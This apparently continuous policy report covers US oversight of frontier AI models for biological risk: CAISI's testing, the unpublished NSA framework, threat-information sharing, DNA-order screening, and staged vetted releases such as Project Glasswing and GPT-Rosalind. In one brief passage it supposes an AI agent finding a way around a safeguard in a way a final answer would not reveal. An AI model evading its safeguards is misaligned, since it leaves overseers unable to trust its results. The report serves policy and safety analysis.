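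If biology were added, another body would have to judge whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, because the NSA specialises in signals intelligence and computer security. Officials would also have to choose that threshold, which OpenAI and Anthropic currently define differently. The trusted partners would change too, for instance from power companies and banks to vaccine developers and public-health laboratories.

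### The framework nobody has published

The administration met its deadline of 1 August. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a scheme for testing hacking ability, which matches the order.

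On 10 September CBS News found that the White House had still not released the text. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

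The administration has not announced any extension of the framework to biology. The framework's text is unpublished, so outsiders can't rule out that officials have quietly agreed more with the companies than the order required. But developers who have not seen the framework, including the university laboratories that build specialised biology models, cannot plan a release around it.

Mingyan Liu criticizes the design even as a cyber measure. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. She also points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

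Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor adds time and cost but considers both manageable. A biological version would need centres with different expertise, because she chose hers for their record in AI and cybersecurity. Separating the people who set a threshold from those who apply it would be easy to do for biology too.

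### Money, staff and leadership

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). This money has to cover cyber, chemical and other risks as well as biology. Good evidence about biological risk is expensive to gather, especially when it requires a laboratory trial large enough to settle whether models help novices.

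CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and gave no reason, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director, and other staff have left.

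These losses may matter more than the budget, because biological testing depends on a few people who have security clearances and understand both the models and the laboratory work. A company also needs to know whom to call when it finds something alarming shortly before a launch.

CAISI may not have to do everything itself, since it can borrow specialists from other agencies and companies already pay for outside tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluators, and in September 2026 six companies promised in the White House Accord to use external auditors. But a company can limit what a private evaluator sees, or stop using one. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what role is left for government testing if the largest companies are encouraged to build or hire their own evaluators.

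In biology, at least, a small CAISI could concentrate on work that private testers cannot easily do. They have no routine access to classified intelligence, and they cannot brief the agencies that would respond to an attack. CAISI could leave routine benchmarks to others, though it would still need enough scientists to tell a sound private evaluation from a poor one. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

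### CAISI's distance from the White House

CAISI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has been taking a larger role in managing it. On 12 October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change.

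In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that displease the technology industry, including findings about biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money.

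CAISI cannot stop a release, so a serious biological finding may achieve nothing unless it quickly reaches an official senior enough to call the developer's chief executive. But those officials also want American companies to release models fast. No public report has identified a case in which they changed a result, though an informal reporting line leaves fewer records, which would make a change harder to detect. CAISI could guard against such changes by writing down its conclusion and sending it to the developer before any political appointee comments on it.

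### Secret results

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing them while they implemented the new order, although it continued to evaluate models internally. They also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

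CAISI has still published some guidance, but reports on how particular models performed are missing. In October, it issued ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Part of a biological evaluation has to stay secret, because publishing it could spread dangerous information and make the test questions less useful. Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Officials can still publish the conclusion. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

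A sensible compromise is to publish the verdict and the test conditions but keep the questions and answers secret. SecureBio's public report on GPT-6.2 Astra comes close to this. If CAISI did the same, rival developers could learn that a problem existed, customers could see whether the company had addressed it, and the company would have a stronger reason to act on the findings.

### Short deadlines and changing models

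Release schedules leave testers little time. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra and reported its findings four days before the model's release. Four days may be enough to adjust a filter but is hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again. The June order's 30 days would be better, but still far too short for a new laboratory trial.

Models that act as agents take longer to examine. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that earlier methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. Testers who don't look at every step can miss a serious mistake. In biology, they would also want to know whether the agent had found a way around a safeguard, which a correct final answer would not reveal.

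Longer tests can delay a release. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing, whoever ran it, could slow deployment and hold back innovation. Testers can avoid some of the delay by starting earlier. If CAISI examined a partly trained model, it could prepare its questions and find the obvious problems before the company set a launch date. The final test could then focus on what had changed. Early results would be provisional, because later training can add abilities.

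Changes made after the test are harder to deal with. A company can retrain a model, loosen a filter or connect the model to new laboratory tools, and a reassuring result from a month earlier may then be of little use. SecureBio's repeated tests have already found changes in which requests released models refuse. NIST says CAISI's agreements provide for assessment after release, so officials can test a model again if they know that something has changed and have the staff to do it.

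Companies could tell CAISI when they change a tested model in ways that affect biological risk. An adjusted filter may need only a quick, automated check of what the model refuses, while new training or new tools would require new tests of what it can do. Without this reporting and retesting, a developer could pass an evaluation and then sell a substantially different model under the same name. Retesting helps most with hosted models, because the developer can still fix or withdraw them.

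### The 120-day review

Biology appears in a wider federal review. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four runs a health or science agency.

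*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock. The deadline is therefore about 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, members agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover biosecurity and dual-use applications, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

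The task force's own report to Trump will cover subjects including standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force's charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Clayton expects rules to emerge through dialogue and has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Unlike CAISI, both have legal powers over the firms they supervise.

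The review includes biosecurity, but testing models for biological risks would take further steps. The task force could recommend a biological counterpart to the June framework, with its own threshold and trusted partners, which the president could set up as another voluntary scheme. The task force could also settle whether CAISI or the security agencies should lead. Requiring every developer to submit its models would probably take an act of Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

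## Sharing information about threats and capabilities

Testers learn what a model can do, and a company's monitoring team learns what some users try to do with it. Much of this knowledge is more useful to others, such as governments that can stockpile vaccines against a threat the company discovers. Intelligence agencies, in turn, may understand a foreign weapons programme but need companies to adjust their chatbots' filters.

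The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants developers to share what they know with each other, other industries and governments. It distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company tells an authority about something that has already gone wrong, usually within a fixed period. Information sharing can start earlier, while there is still time to prevent harm. It can happen through four routes, each of which has a gap.

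| Route | What people share | Main channel now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | New abilities, test results, suspicious users | CAISI's agreements and informal briefings | An office with a duty to receive reports and pass them on |
| Government to developer | Intelligence about real attackers, results of official tests | Public threat assessments, CAISI and ad hoc briefings | A permanent classified channel that covers biology |
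| Developer to developer | Ways past safeguards, threats, dangerous abilities | The Frontier Model Forum and direct contacts | Developers outside the Forum, and published rules |
| Developers and governments to and from DNA suppliers | Weaknesses in screening, suspicious orders | Screening rules and one-off projects | A routine way to connect a worrying chat with a worrying order |

### Telling the government about a dangerous ability

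American developers can already brief officials whenever they like. The Forum's examples of topics for these briefings include a new capability, an emerging threat and early results from a company's own attempts to misuse its model. The briefings are quick to arrange but depend on goodwill and contacts. A university laboratory that finds something alarming in its own model may not know whom to call.

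O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, designed a more formal system after interviewing 66 experts. They adapted it from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Their system would work like this:

1. A finder discovers a dangerous ability. The finder could be the developer, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government tester.
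2. The finder tells the developer and a central office, the coordinator. The report identifies the model, gives the full results of the relevant tests and describes the safeguards, including any the developer still plans to add.
3. The coordinator checks what kind of danger the report concerns and how urgent it is, then sends it to the agency that leads on that danger.
4. The lead agency confirms the finding with a working group of defenders. For biology, these could include health agencies, AI companies and DNA suppliers.
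5. The defenders prepare before the ability becomes public. If many lives are at risk, the lead agency passes responsibility to the president and the National Security Council.

The system is meant to give defenders as much time as possible, which it can do only while attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. If an open-weight model with the ability is already online, attackers can get it, and they may soon learn what it can do.

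O'Brien and colleagues describe a biological scenario. Academics testing an open-source design tool before its release find that it could help someone design dangerous viruses, some of which DNA screening would miss. If the developer doesn't report this, the academics can tell the coordinator themselves through a protected channel. A working group led by the defence and health departments confirms the result in a government laboratory. Officials then ask the developer to restrict the tool to vetted users, while suppliers improve their screening and vaccine researchers look for ways to use the tool. In this scenario, defenders have 6 to 12 months before other groups could build something similar.

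The proposal also identifies four gaps in the American system in 2024. Tests were unreliable, and experts disagreed about which abilities were dangerous. Companies and researchers had reasons to withhold information. No office had the staff and authority to handle reports. For some dangers, no agency clearly had the job of responding.

Biology is better placed than most subjects on the last of these, because health agencies already have a duty to prepare for outbreaks. The lack of a suitable office has become worse since January 2025, when President Trump revoked an order by President Biden. In 2024, that order let the Commerce Department require developers of the largest models to report some test results.

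O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That cost is small by federal standards but equals four-fifths of CAISI's budget. They suggest that CAISI's predecessor could host the coordinator, partly because it is not a regulator. CAISI would need more money to take on the work today.

A coordinator would also need to state clearly what it wants reported. If the rules are vague, some companies will report everything to avoid blame, and the few serious reports will be hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a standard form and a short list of priority levels, like the one the US cybersecurity agency uses to decide which software flaws need action. Several experts they interviewed warned against waiting for a sudden jump in ability, because many small improvements can add up to the same danger.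 The Bio Capabilities Index could help a coordinator notice such a gradual rise.

### Telling developers about real attackers

Governments also have information that developers need, and some of it is public. In explaining its biology safeguards for Fable 5, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment as evidence that sophisticated actors want to misuse biotechnology. A public assessment can justify a stricter filter, but it gives engineers little help deciding what the filter should catch.

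Rebecca Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to fill this gap. A fusion centre brings together analysts from several organisations to compare information that each would otherwise hold alone. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants government and the leading AI companies to set up the new centre in partnership, with protections for civil liberties.

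Companies and intelligence agencies would share information with each other. Companies would quickly report suspicious behaviour in a consistent format, leaving out unnecessary details. Intelligence agencies would tell companies how hostile groups try to acquire weapons, which would help companies choose realistic tests and design better filters. Both would then work on shared assessments and prepare for a crisis together.

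Hersman wants the centre to put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats first. Companies and officials have practice exchanging warnings about cyber attacks because these are common, but they have no established way to do so for biological threats. Hersman argues that existing bodies lack the legal powers, secure computers and staff with high enough security clearances. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum can pass on warnings, but she sees their role as mostly voluntary and unclassified.

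Hersman also sees an opportunity in a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, which gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies, including to share threat intelligence. But the memorandum focuses on cyber threats, and she thinks it still treats these partnerships as separate arrangements.

The 2024 coordinator would mostly handle information about models, and could take a report from a graduate student with no clearance, while the fusion centre would mostly handle information about people and weapons programmes that is restricted to cleared staff. A government that built only the fusion centre would hear little from university laboratories.

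Security clearances create a problem even for the largest companies. If two employees learn from a secret briefing that a certain pattern of questions is a serious warning sign, they can't explain to the uncleared engineers who maintain the filter why it should change, and the engineers can't judge whether the change is worth the extra refusals. Officials could reduce this problem by adding an unclassified instruction to each secret briefing. They can also keep the intelligence to themselves and use it in classified model tests, but those tests don't help a company recognise a hostile user.

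### Warning other developers

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information with each other voluntarily. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its restrictions. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A company that finds its model unexpectedly good at virology could therefore warn other companies before they release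 similarly capable models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared information in these categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Outsiders can't check how much of it concerned biology. A commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter also thinks companies may be more willing to share sensitive research privately than to publish it, which is a good reason to have such a forum.

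The Forum's small membership is a more serious limit. Chris Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves out xAI, every Chinese developer and the universities that build biology models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five sets of users whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic discovered the first in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made a pathogen more dangerous, and the scientists planned to do it at a military institute. Together, these facts led the company to investigate, although neither proved bad intent.

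Investigators traced the request to a platform that was secretly reselling access to Claude in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's customers included dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind the platform, and told the authorities and the other AI companies affected.

The operator was back within days. It also changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models, which were more permissive. Anthropic's bans and filters had pushed some of the activity to its competitors, who could not have understood what they were seeing without a warning. To work, such a warning has to reach the developers with the weakest safeguards, who may not belong to the Forum.

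The disclosure is less reassuring than some of the coverage suggested. In the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz says the company disrupted several potential plots. Filters blocked the requests in the first case and limited a researcher to older, weaker models in the second. In the other three, the work went ahead largely or entirely unblocked, because the filters were mainly meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and this research had plausible medical uses. Anthropic later banned those accounts, in at least two cases for using Claude from a country it does not serve.

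### Sharing with DNA suppliers

An AI developer may see someone ask for help with a design, and a DNA supplier may see someone order the corresponding material, but neither normally sees both. O'Brien and colleagues include DNA suppliers among the defenders who should hear about dangerous abilities, but suppliers are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. The new federal screening policy does not connect suppliers' reports of flagged orders with what AI companies know about the same customer.

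The clearest success so far is the repair of software that suppliers use to screen orders. Researchers at Microsoft found that people could use AI protein-design tools to get past it. They kept the details confidential while the software was open to misuse, helped to repair it, and published an account in *Science* in 2025. The Washington Times (2025) presents the work as an example of industry acting on a biological threat without waiting for government.

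The 2024 proposal described much the same sequence, in which researchers find a weakness, tell the people who can repair it and wait before publishing. The makers of the screening software could repair the weakness by updating it, but the developers of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that even the repaired software will be enough, and he and his colleagues ask whether designing a new harmful function might be easier than detecting one that nobody has seen before.

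Two proposals would give DNA suppliers more information than the sequence alone. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends that suppliers check the records attached to a design before making the DNA. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that design tools attach a signed certificate to each result, stating what the user asked the tool to make. A supplier could then see that a customer had requested a harmful property even if the sequence looked unfamiliar.

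Users of open-weight tools could remove the certificate, and scientists who design sequences by hand would not have one. Suppliers that refused every order without a certificate would therefore turn away a lot of ordinary research. They could still ask more questions when an order that already looks unusual has no certificate.

### Pooling weak signals

A careful attacker might consult several models, order from several DNA suppliers and buy equipment somewhere else, so each company would see only slightly odd behaviour. RAND's August 2026 report *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* sets out nine layers of protection, assuming that an attacker may get past any one of them. In its main findings, which appear in Homeland Security Newswire under the same title, RAND argues for central infrastructure to combine warning signs from different companies, since no single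 organisation could provide it alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could help. Suppose 100 million people use AI models or buy laboratory supplies, and 100 of them, or one in a million, are planning a biological attack. Two AI developers, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller each watch for a different warning sign. Each sign appears in 80% of attackers and 4% of everyone else, so it is 20 times as common among attackers (a likelihood ratio of 20).

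To update the odds that someone is an attacker, an analyst multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new sign. The starting odds are about 1 to 1,000,000. One sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises them to 20 to 1,000,000. Four such signs, if independent, multiply the starting odds by 20 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 160,000. That gives odds of 0.16 to 1, or a probability of about 14% (0.16 divided by 1.16).

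| Signs that a person shows | Attackers | Harmless people | Chance that the person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 4,000,000 | 0.002%, or 20 in a million |
| Two | 64 | 160,000 | 0.04% |
| Three | 51 | 6,400 | 0.8% |
| All four | 41 | 256 | 14% |

No company could investigate four million customers for showing a single sign. A team that saw all four signs could realistically investigate the roughly 300 people who showed every one. It would miss the 59 attackers who did not, so it might also want to examine some people who showed three.

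This result depends on the signs being independent among harmless people, and in biology they often won't be. Suppose 100,000 of the harmless people are virologists whose normal work produces all four signs. Each sign can still be 20 times as common among attackers as among harmless people overall. But the people who show all four signs now include the 100,000 virologists, a few hundred other harmless people and the same 41 attackers. The chance that someone with all four signs is an attacker drops from 14% to 0.04%, so the four signs identify attackers no better than two independent signs would.

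Copied warnings would be worse. If the other three organisations flag the customer only because the first developer sent an alert, the centre has four reports but only one piece of evidence, and the chance is still 20 in a million. Every report therefore needs to record what the organisation saw directly and what came from someone else.

User vetting could restore much of the value of pooling. If analysts could recognise the virologists and knew that none of them was an attacker, the chance for the remaining people would return to about 15%. But an attacker with a real virology job would escape notice, so vetted users would still need some monitoring. Pooling would be less effective against a government weapons programme, which can make much of what it needs and may have little reason to approach several suppliers.

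### Customer privacy and false accusations

A centre can combine four signs only if it knows that they belong to the same person. Companies would have to share names, payment details or other identifiers, which many customers would reasonably resent. Sometimes a company has no record to share, because some business customers pay for services that do not retain their prompts. The platform in Anthropic's first case used such a service. Anthropic now argues that developers need to keep some data to offer advanced biological abilities safely.

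Companies could limit the intrusion by keeping records only for the most sensitive biology requests. They could also compare scrambled identifiers first, and open the records only when several companies had independently flagged the same person. These measures would protect most customers but work poorly against people who change identities or buy through a reseller. One account in Anthropic's report served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A centre that treated it as one person could have combined harmless questions from several scientists into a suspicious profile.

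Even in the favourable version of the example, about six in seven people with all four signs are innocent. Real searches also turn up a lot of harmless work. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

As information spreads, people can describe it with more certainty than the original source did. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists in its five cases meant any harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the findings before publication, nevertheless described the scientists to The New York Times as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". He may be right about some of them, but the published evidence does not establish this.

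A shared warning could cause several companies to ban a legitimate researcher at once, leaving the researcher with no alternative and no idea who made the accusation. When a user matches a warning, someone who understands the science should therefore review the case before any ban, and anyone banned should be able to appeal. Warnings should expire unless someone finds new evidence.

### Trade secrets, antitrust law and dangerous details

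Companies worry that officials or rivals will leak what they share. O'Brien and colleagues would keep the most valuable commercial information out of reports: the model's architecture, training data and training methods, none of which a health agency needs to prepare for a dangerous ability. They would also exempt any remaining trade secrets from public-records requests. This seems workable, as long as the coordinator asks only for what it needs.

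Antitrust concerns are harder to resolve because the law restricts what competitors may agree to. O'Brien and colleagues found that uncertainty about the law had discouraged companies from exchanging test results. The Forum's members have since worked with their lawyers to agree on categories of information to share, which suggests that a narrow exchange is manageable.

The antitrust risk grows if companies also agree on what to do. A warning that a model is unusually good at virology concerns safety, but an agreement between six competitors to delay their next models for three months also affects what customers can buy, and a court might see it as collusion. Companies can lower the risk by sharing the evidence and then deciding separately, but they lose some of the benefit of coordination. If public safety requires an agreed delay, Congress could write a limited exemption for it. O’Brien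 and colleagues recommend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a template for protecting organisations that share information, though that law deals with cyber threats and a biological version would need its own definitions.

Some reports would themselves be information hazards. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on reporting tiers for biological tests in March 2025, and a tiered system could apply to all four routes. The public might learn that testers had found a problem, other developers would learn which safeguard to strengthen, and only the specialists fixing the problem would get the full details. Limiting access is especially important for a central office, because a database of every known weakness would be an obvious target for spies. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the coordinator to collect only what it needs to direct each report to the right agency.

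### Fear of punishment

A company that reports a problem may attract more criticism than one that says nothing. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Representative Greg Casar (2026) sent the company questions on 10 August and received a reply two weeks later. He called it insufficient, partly because Anthropic had not released the logs he had asked for. Members of Congress have good reason to ask such questions, but other companies will have noticed that disclosure led to demands for more information. A company with a biological finding may be even more reluctant to disclose it, since its logs could contain dangerous information.

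Researchers also face legal risks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that confirming a dangerous ability might break the law, for instance if checking a design requires making something illegal. Employees and contractors who want to report a problem that their company has ignored may have signed confidentiality agreements. The proposal would give them a protected way to report to officials who understand AI risks, because the staff of ordinary government hotlines often don't.

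Legal protection for reports would help, but Congress would have to write it narrowly. A company should not be penalized for the act of reporting a dangerous ability, but it should still be responsible for releasing the model anyway or ignoring earlier warnings. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and increase them for those that deliberately conceal a problem. That would make silence riskier than reporting for a company that expects the problem to come out.

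## Staged release and vetted access

A warning about a dangerous ability helps only if somebody has time to act on it. Staged release is one way to provide that time. The developer opens a model to one group at a time and checks the results before adding the next. People must pass vetting to join the middle groups, which get abilities the public does not.

### Five stages

A cautious release of a hosted frontier model would go through the five stages below. No American law requires this order, and companies sometimes merge stages.

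| Stage | Evidence that should open it | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Early test results, and proof that nobody can copy the weights unnoticed | The developer |
| Government testers | The developer's own results, detailed enough to show testers where to look | The developer, by agreement with CAISI or UK AISI |
| Selected defenders | An ability that defenders can use, and partners who can keep the model secure | The developer, which may consult officials |
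| Vetted professionals | No serious misuse among the defenders, and identity checks that work for thousands of applicants | The developer, in some programmes together with the US government |
| General public | Safeguards that outside experts have tried and failed to break, and word from defenders that their urgent work is finished | The developer |

Securing the model's weights comes first, because anyone who stole them would bypass every later stage. The early decisions then depend mostly on what the model can do, and the last one depends on whether its safeguards hold. Giving defenders access can also produce evidence that official testers lack the time to gather, because several weeks of real work in a vaccine laboratory may reveal abilities that a short test misses.

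Developers now release models so often that the staged releases of successive models would overlap. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. If officials, defenders and professionals each got a month of exclusive access in turn, the public would wait 90 days, and the next model would arrive about halfway through. A company can't vet every user again for every model at that pace, so it has to decide which approvals carry over.

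### Project Glasswing

The clearest precedent for a staged release concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview after tests showed it was extraordinarily good at finding security holes in software. It gave access to about 50 partners, mostly American companies, in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The partners, who included Amazon, Google and Nvidia, were to find the holes in their own systems before hackers had a similar tool.

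In the first month Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. It released Fable, a public version of Mythos with safeguards, the same month.

On 6 October Anthropic made Glasswing part of a larger scheme with three tiers, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to answer applicants within a few days. The middle tier adds simulated attacks on systems the applicant has permission to test. Reviews for this tier may take a few weeks, and individual researchers cannot apply for it. The top tier is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and similar targets, and Anthropic reviews each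 applicant with the US government, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

Anthropic also measured whether the tiers differ in practice. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-step hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. For users outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times, about as often as with no safeguards.

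Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the data come from 33 reports, cover only some partners and combine findings sorted in different ways. Anthropic believes the true number is higher. However, the total doesn't show how many of these flaws have been repaired, and owners remain exposed until they are.

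SecureBio calls the early access an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Anthropic picked the partners, set the timetable and reported the results. A less careful developer with the same model could have released it commercially in April.

### Why patching software is a poor guide to biology

Glasswing's partners could use the same tool to find a software flaw and help fix it. A software company that learns of a flaw can write a fix, test it on its own computers and send it to customers, sometimes within days. An attack that uses the flaw then stops working on every machine that installs the fix.

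Defenders can't patch human immune systems as they patch software. A model might propose a promising vaccine in an afternoon, but people still have to test it on volunteers, get it authorised, manufacture it and persuade others to take it. Defenders also can't work through a list of weaknesses as they would with a program's code, because an attacker might choose any of many agents, and a vaccine usually protects against one of them or a few close relatives. Security teams can check their work by attacking their own systems, but no responsible laboratory could check its defences by exposing the public to a dangerous pathogen.

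Disclosure is also harder for biological weaknesses than for software flaws. Publishing a software flaw does little harm once it is repaired, but the details of a biological weakness may remain useful to an attacker for years. Defenders therefore have to share those details with fewer people, all of them vetted.

Biology favours the defender in one respect, because an attacker's physical work takes time, which gives suppliers and investigators a chance to notice it. But if the attack succeeds, the agent may spread by itself, and defenders will then need the slow countermeasures they did not have time to finish.

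### How long the head start lasts

Defenders lose their head start when attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic expected other developers to release Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, possibly without comparable safeguards, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. Open-weight models may catch up sooner. Recent estimates put them roughly four months behind the best hosted models, though the gap depends on how researchers measure it. Once an open-weight model has the ability, a company can no longer keep it from attackers by vetting its own users.

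Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears 120 days after a company finishes a model. If officials first examine the model for 30 days, the maximum the June order allows for models with advanced hacking abilities, and defenders get it only after that, they have 90 days to use it before the equivalent appears.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international organisation that funds vaccine development, has a goal called the 100 Days Mission. It aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a threat, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*. Even if vaccine developers met that goal, they would finish 10 days after the open-weight model appeared. If they got the model on the same day as the officials, they would finish 20 days before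 it appeared. Giving selected defenders access while the government is still testing would therefore help, provided that they can keep the model secure.

The vaccine would probably take longer. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators did not authorise the first fully tested vaccines until that December. After authorisation, most people still have to wait for a dose. The 100 days also start only when scientists know which threat they face, and they would not learn that from the release of a new model. They could use a head start to prepare for known families of virus, but not to finish a vaccine against a weapon that nobody has seen.

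Other defences fit the window better.

| Defence | Ready within 90 days? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring at other AI companies | Yes | Each company can update its hosted models centrally |
| Software that screens DNA orders | Often | Its makers can distribute a repair once they know what to look for, but suppliers must install it |
| Emergency plans and checks of existing medical stocks | Mostly | Health agencies need no new product or approval |
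| Disease surveillance | Partly | Analysts can improve software quickly, while new sampling sites take longer |
| New vaccines, factories and stockpiles | No | Trials, construction and manufacture take too long |

These judgements are rough, but they affect who should get a model first. The makers of DNA screening software should be among the first, because they could finish something useful before the head start ends. Vaccine developers, who seem the obvious choice, can make good use of long-term access.

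### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI first offered less restricted models to selected institutions that had service agreements with it. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* notice, the company acknowledged that its ordinary safeguards could create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for the life sciences, has since become OpenAI's main vetted-access programme. At the launch on 16 April 2026, OpenAI accepted only business customers in the United States. It opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved people in a secure setting. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen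 and Moderna.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the programme's two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for work at the frontier of biology and includes the GPT-6 version of the model. An organisation in the Discovery tier needs a further review before it can move to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users, which makes sense if they have passed fewer checks.

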